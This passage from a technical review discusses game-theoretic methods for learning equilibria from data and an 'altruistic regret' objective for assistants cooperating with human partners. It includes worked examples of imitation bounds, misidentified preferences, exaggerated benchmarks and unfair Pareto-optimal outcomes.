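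Freihaut, Viano and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Equilibria from Data*, object that both algorithms loop over every deviation, and the number of deviations grows exponentially with the number of states. With 10 states and 3 actions, one agent has 3³⁰ deviations, about 200 trillion. They also point out that the analysis doesn't cover how many demonstrations or questions the algorithms need. Tang and colleagues leave practical versions to future work.

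Freihaut and colleagues' own methods, which aim for a low NashConv in two-player zero-sum games, avoid the exponential scaling. MAIL-BRO uses a program that computes best responses, and it needs a number of questions proportional to 1/ε⁴, where ε is now the target NashConv. MURMAIL doesn't use such a program but needs a number proportional to 1/ε⁸, so halving ε takes up to 256 times as many questions. Freihaut and colleagues also prove that for any algorithm that can't ask questions, there is a game in which NashConv stays above a constant even with unlimited demonstrations. *Rate optimal learning of equilibria from data* (2025) extends this impossibility result and proposes another interactive method. *Matching Multiple Experts* (2026) proves that copying can still give a good approximate equilibrium in the special case where the experts play dominant strategies, which are best whatever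 the others do.

### Scoring an assistant by its partner's shortfall

People may also react to an assistant in ways that recorded human conversations don't show. *Social Cooperation in Conversational AI Agents* (Çelikok, Bandyopadhyay and Loftin, 2025) describes a hypothetical assistant that allocates work unfairly in a software team. The team members stop telling it about their personal constraints, and it doesn't learn to ask, because people in its training data didn't withhold such information from each other.

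They model the assistant and its partner as players in a repeated game with payoffs between 0 and 1. Each player has a private type, which determines their payoffs. The partner comes from a population whose members adapt to others well enough to have low external regret. Any two members also earn nearly as much together as in some Pareto-optimal equilibrium, meaning a Nash equilibrium of the one-round game that no other equilibrium improves on for both players. The assistant's score is

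altruistic regret = sum over rounds of [b − partner's payoff]

where b is the partner's payoff in the Pareto-optimal equilibrium that is worst for the partner.

The benchmark is an equilibrium because low external regret rules out some better outcomes, such as mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma from the first section. Requiring Pareto optimality excludes poor equilibria, such as both going right in the coordination game. The proof in *On the Complexity of Learning to Cooperate*, an earlier paper by the same researchers (Loftin, Bandyopadhyay and Çelikok, 2024), suggests why they use the worst remaining equilibrium. Different pairs may settle on different equilibria, so a member paired with another can count only on the worst one.

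An advantage of altruistic regret over a best-response gap is that the assistant can't improve its score by making all of its partner's options equally bad. In the coordination game, an assistant that goes left a third of the time leaves its partner with an average of 2/3 a round whatever the partner does. The partner's best-response gap is then zero, but b is 2, so the altruistic regret is 4/3 a round.

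Since b depends only on the two types, minimising altruistic regret is the same as maximising the partner's payoff, and the assistant's own payoff doesn't count. In the prisoner's dilemma b is 1, and a partner with low external regret soon learns to defect. If the assistant keeps cooperating, the partner gets 5 and the assistant gets 0, so altruistic regret is −4 a round. Mutual defection gives 0, so an assistant that lets itself be exploited does better on this objective. Çelikok and colleagues expect that in practical tasks, outcomes with low regret for the partner will also have low regret for the assistant, but this game is an exception.

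### Imitate, then commit

Çelikok and colleagues prove that an assistant can achieve low altruistic regret by imitating the population for a few rounds and then committing to a fixed policy.

| Both choose | Assistant earns | Partner earns |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.6 |

Suppose the assistant and its partner both chose A in 80% of the imitation rounds and both chose B in the other 20%. The assistant then commits to A for the rest of the game with probability 0.8, or to B with probability 0.2. A partner with low external regret learns to match the assistant's action and averages 0.2 a round, the same as before. In general, the assistant picks one of the partner's past actions at random and commits to the mix of actions it played when the partner chose that action.

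Imitating for only S rounds of a longer game saves a great deal of data, because the number of possible histories grows exponentially with the number of rounds. With N actions and K recorded interactions, the part of the bound that comes from imperfect imitation is

N^(2(S+1)) × (number of types) × S² × (ln K)/K

With 2 actions and 2 types, reducing this to 0.1 takes about 36 million recordings for 5 rounds of imitation and about 10⁶⁸ for 100 rounds.

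However, the imitation phase has to be long enough for the pair to earn, on average, nearly as much as in a Pareto-optimal equilibrium. Suppose two members earn nothing in their first two rounds, while they signal their types, and then earn 1 a round. Over five rounds, they fall short by an average of 0.4 a round. In a 100-round game, the bound multiplies this shortfall by 2.9, giving 1.16, which is more than the largest possible regret per round. With 20 rounds of imitation, this part of the bound falls to 0.26, but imitation needs about 10¹⁸ recordings. These are worst-case figures, and a population with few conventions might need far fewer recordings. The recordings must also include both players' types, which people rarely state in ordinary conversations.

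The paper has no experiments. Its theorem is about repeated games with a small set of actions, and using such an objective to train language models remains a proposal.

### Misread preferences

An assistant that misreads its partner's type may serve the wrong preferences throughout. Loftin and colleagues analyse this problem for populations whose members signal their types in their opening moves. If the opening lasts five rounds and each of the two players has two actions, there are 1,024 possible openings. An assistant that has seen half of them fails to identify itself properly about 48% of the time. When it fails, its partner may switch to any policy with low external regret and never reveal its own type. In the worst case, altruistic regret reaches its maximum of 1 per round.

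Their proof calculates this regret using the type that the assistant wrongly assumes, but the true regret can be almost as large. Suppose each player chooses a brief or a detailed style, and the assistant earns 1 if the styles match and 0 otherwise. A partner who likes detail earns 1 if both are detailed, 0.1 if only the partner is, and 0 if the partner is brief. A partner who likes brevity has the same payoffs with the styles swapped. If the assistant mistakes the first partner for the second and commits to being brief, the partner stays detailed and earns 0.1 instead of 1. The true regret is 0.9 a round, and the assistant calculates it as 1. Regret this high should make the assistant doubt its assumption, but the method doesn't let it change its policy once it has committed.

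MALICE and BLADES never estimate the agents' payoffs, so they avoid this kind of error. But if the expert misjudged the agents, the learner will copy the expert's mistakes.

### Partners who exaggerate

Çelikok and colleagues don't consider partners who misrepresent their type. With only one partner, an assistant that fully minimises altruistic regret gives the partner little reason to lie, because it already tries to maximise the payoff of whatever type the partner reports. But if the assistant stops improving once it believes altruistic regret is zero, a partner can get more help by exaggerating the benchmark.

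Overstating a benchmark can also benefit someone who shares an assistant with others. Suppose an assistant divides 10 hours between two colleagues, each hour is worth 1 point to whoever gets it, and each colleague's true benchmark is 5. An assistant that minimises the larger shortfall gives them 5 hours each. If one claims a benchmark of 9, the assistant equalises the reported shortfalls by giving that colleague 7 hours and the honest one 3. Drivers can't manipulate MALICE or BLADES like this, because neither algorithm uses reports of how satisfied they are. They could if an operator estimated regret from complaints.

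### Unfair benchmarks

In the game with A and B, both matching outcomes are Pareto-optimal equilibria, so b is only 0.1. An assistant that fully minimised altruistic regret would still choose B, where the regret is −0.5 a round. But the theorem guarantees only that altruistic regret is close to zero or below, and always choosing A satisfies this. If the population's convention is A, an assistant that imitates and then commits will keep choosing A.

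The objection that Pareto optimality permits very unfair outcomes is not new, and *AI and the Sense of Self* (2022) raises it in relation to fairness in artificial agents. The definition of altruistic regret makes the problem worse because it excludes an equilibrium only if another is strictly better for both players. If the assistant earned 0.6 at both A and B, moving to B would help the partner without lowering the assistant's payoff, but A would still count as Pareto-optimal and b would still be 0.1.

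The extreme case is an assistant that earns the same whatever happens. No equilibrium is then strictly better for both players than another, so every equilibrium counts. Every policy is also a best response for the assistant, including the one that harms the partner most, so the benchmark falls to what the partner could secure against a hostile assistant. Excluding an equilibrium whenever another is better for one player and no worse for the other would fix this, but it would not remove A from the original game, where the assistant prefers A.

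The mediator's objectives have a similar weakness. If an expert recommends A to two agents with these payoffs, neither gains by disobeying alone, so the expert's regret is zero. A learner that recommends B also has zero regret, so the regret gap does not distinguish between the two recommendations. The value gap for moving from A to B is 0.4, because it measures only the loss of the agent who loses most.
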